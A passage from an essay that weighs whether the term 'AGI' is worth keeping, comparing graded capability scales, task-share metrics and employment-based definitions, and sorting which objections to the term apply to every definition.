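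Graded scales measure how far AI has progressed, rather than whether it has reached AGI. Altman told an interviewer in January 2025 that you could find people who would call each of OpenAI's five levels AGI, and that he hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress. The claims processor could learn from Google DeepMind's scale that a model is "competent", meaning about as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks. She still wouldn't know whether that range includes insurance claims, or whether the model can work for a week without supervision. To get a date, she would also have to choose a level, so she would still need a threshold.

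A scale works better if it measures what she asked about. One such scale is the share of remote work hours done by AI. In the invented example, the share is 40 per cent in 2029, 60 per cent in 2030 and 85 per cent in 2034. She can look for the year it passes 50 per cent, while a minister responsible for unemployment benefits might worry at 10 per cent.

A definition of AGI written for the purpose can do equally well. MIRI's 2013 essay leaned towards Nilsson's employment test, which is already about jobs. Nilsson at first required programs to perform the jobs people do, but later required only that we be able to automate them, partly because many jobs would probably disappear, as making buggy whips had. Under the revised test, the claims processor would get the 2028 date rather than the 2030 one. As long as she knows that, calling the system an "AGI" does no harm, but it also adds nothing.

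### Reasons to keep an imprecise word

In the MIRI essay, Luke Muehlhauser answered people who said that nobody could say much about AGI because it was ill-defined. He replied that people often do useful work on things they can't define precisely, and gave "number" and "self-driving car" as examples. Merchants did sums for thousands of years before mathematicians agreed on a definition of number. Muehlhauser adopted the employment test as a working definition and expected to choose a new one within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

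The reply works against anyone who thinks research has to wait for a definition, but it works less well for announcements. Merchants who couldn't define "three" still agreed about which baskets held three melons, whereas people who know Astra's test results disagree about whether it is an AGI. The term "self-driving car" is a closer comparison. Engineers could improve the steering without deciding how often a person may take the wheel, but a city that licenses cars to drive with nobody inside has to decide. Muehlhauser's plan to revise his definition fits this comparison, since a rough meaning is good enough until something important depends on the difficult cases.

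A more practical reply is that the term will stay in use because it appears in contracts, laws and forecasts. The contracts are poor evidence for this. Willison records that OpenAI and Microsoft have already stopped tying their payments to AGI, and parties to a contract have a strong incentive to replace the term with a date when enough money depends on it.

Laws and forecasts are harder to change. Scientific American reports that some governments' official strategies and policies mention AGI, and quotes Wang as saying that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". A lawyer whose client is subject to such a policy can't refuse to discuss the term, and neither can a historian who wants to know how good the forecasts of 2023 were. But people can explain a word without using it to make claims of their own. For example, a doctor whose patient reports a "nervous breakdown"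 asks what happened, then writes something more specific in the notes.

The last reply is that any substitute will have the same problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves say that similar disagreements affect "superintelligence", "human-level AI" and "strong AI". "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Narayanan and Kapoor use that phrase in their conclusion, although their objection that nobody can tell from a system alone what its effects will be applies to it too. Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived was no clearer than Huang's announcement about AGI.

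A new term can still help if it has fewer associations. Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers at AI's founding workshop in 1956 wanted to call their work "complex information processing". The article adds that if AGI had a name like "advanced complex information processing", people might be slower to treat machines as human or to fear an apocalypse. But they would still need to specify which tasks count and whom the machine has to outperform.

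### Which objections apply to every definition?

The complaint that nothing changes sharply when AGI arrives applies only to a yes-or-no threshold, and mainly to people who expect a sudden change when a system crosses it. The same is true of Altman's complaint about dates. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer both complaints by publishing their ten scores without saying which total makes a system an AGI.

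The objection that the term creates an illusion of consensus doesn't apply to a definition that an author states and keeps to. The funding committee got into trouble because nobody had stated a definition. The objection that companies will build systems to beat the tests applies to any measurable definition, graded or not, and to a list of specific capabilities.

Two objections apply to every definition of AGI. The first is that the name excites people whatever it means, so a better definition can't fix the problem. The second is that a single goal crowds out alternatives. This applies to a scale of levels as much as to a single threshold, because a laboratory can pursue the next level as single-mindedly as it pursued AGI. But someone can largely avoid both problems by using the term only to describe systems, in a technical report that defines it on the first page.

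Narayanan and Kapoor's most fundamental objection is that a system's abilities are a poor guide to its effects. If the purpose is to predict economic effects, this objection applies to every definition of AGI based on abilities, and just as much to substitutes for the term. A forecaster who replaces "AGI" with "AI that reads scans better than radiologists do" still has to explain why hospitals kept hiring radiologists.
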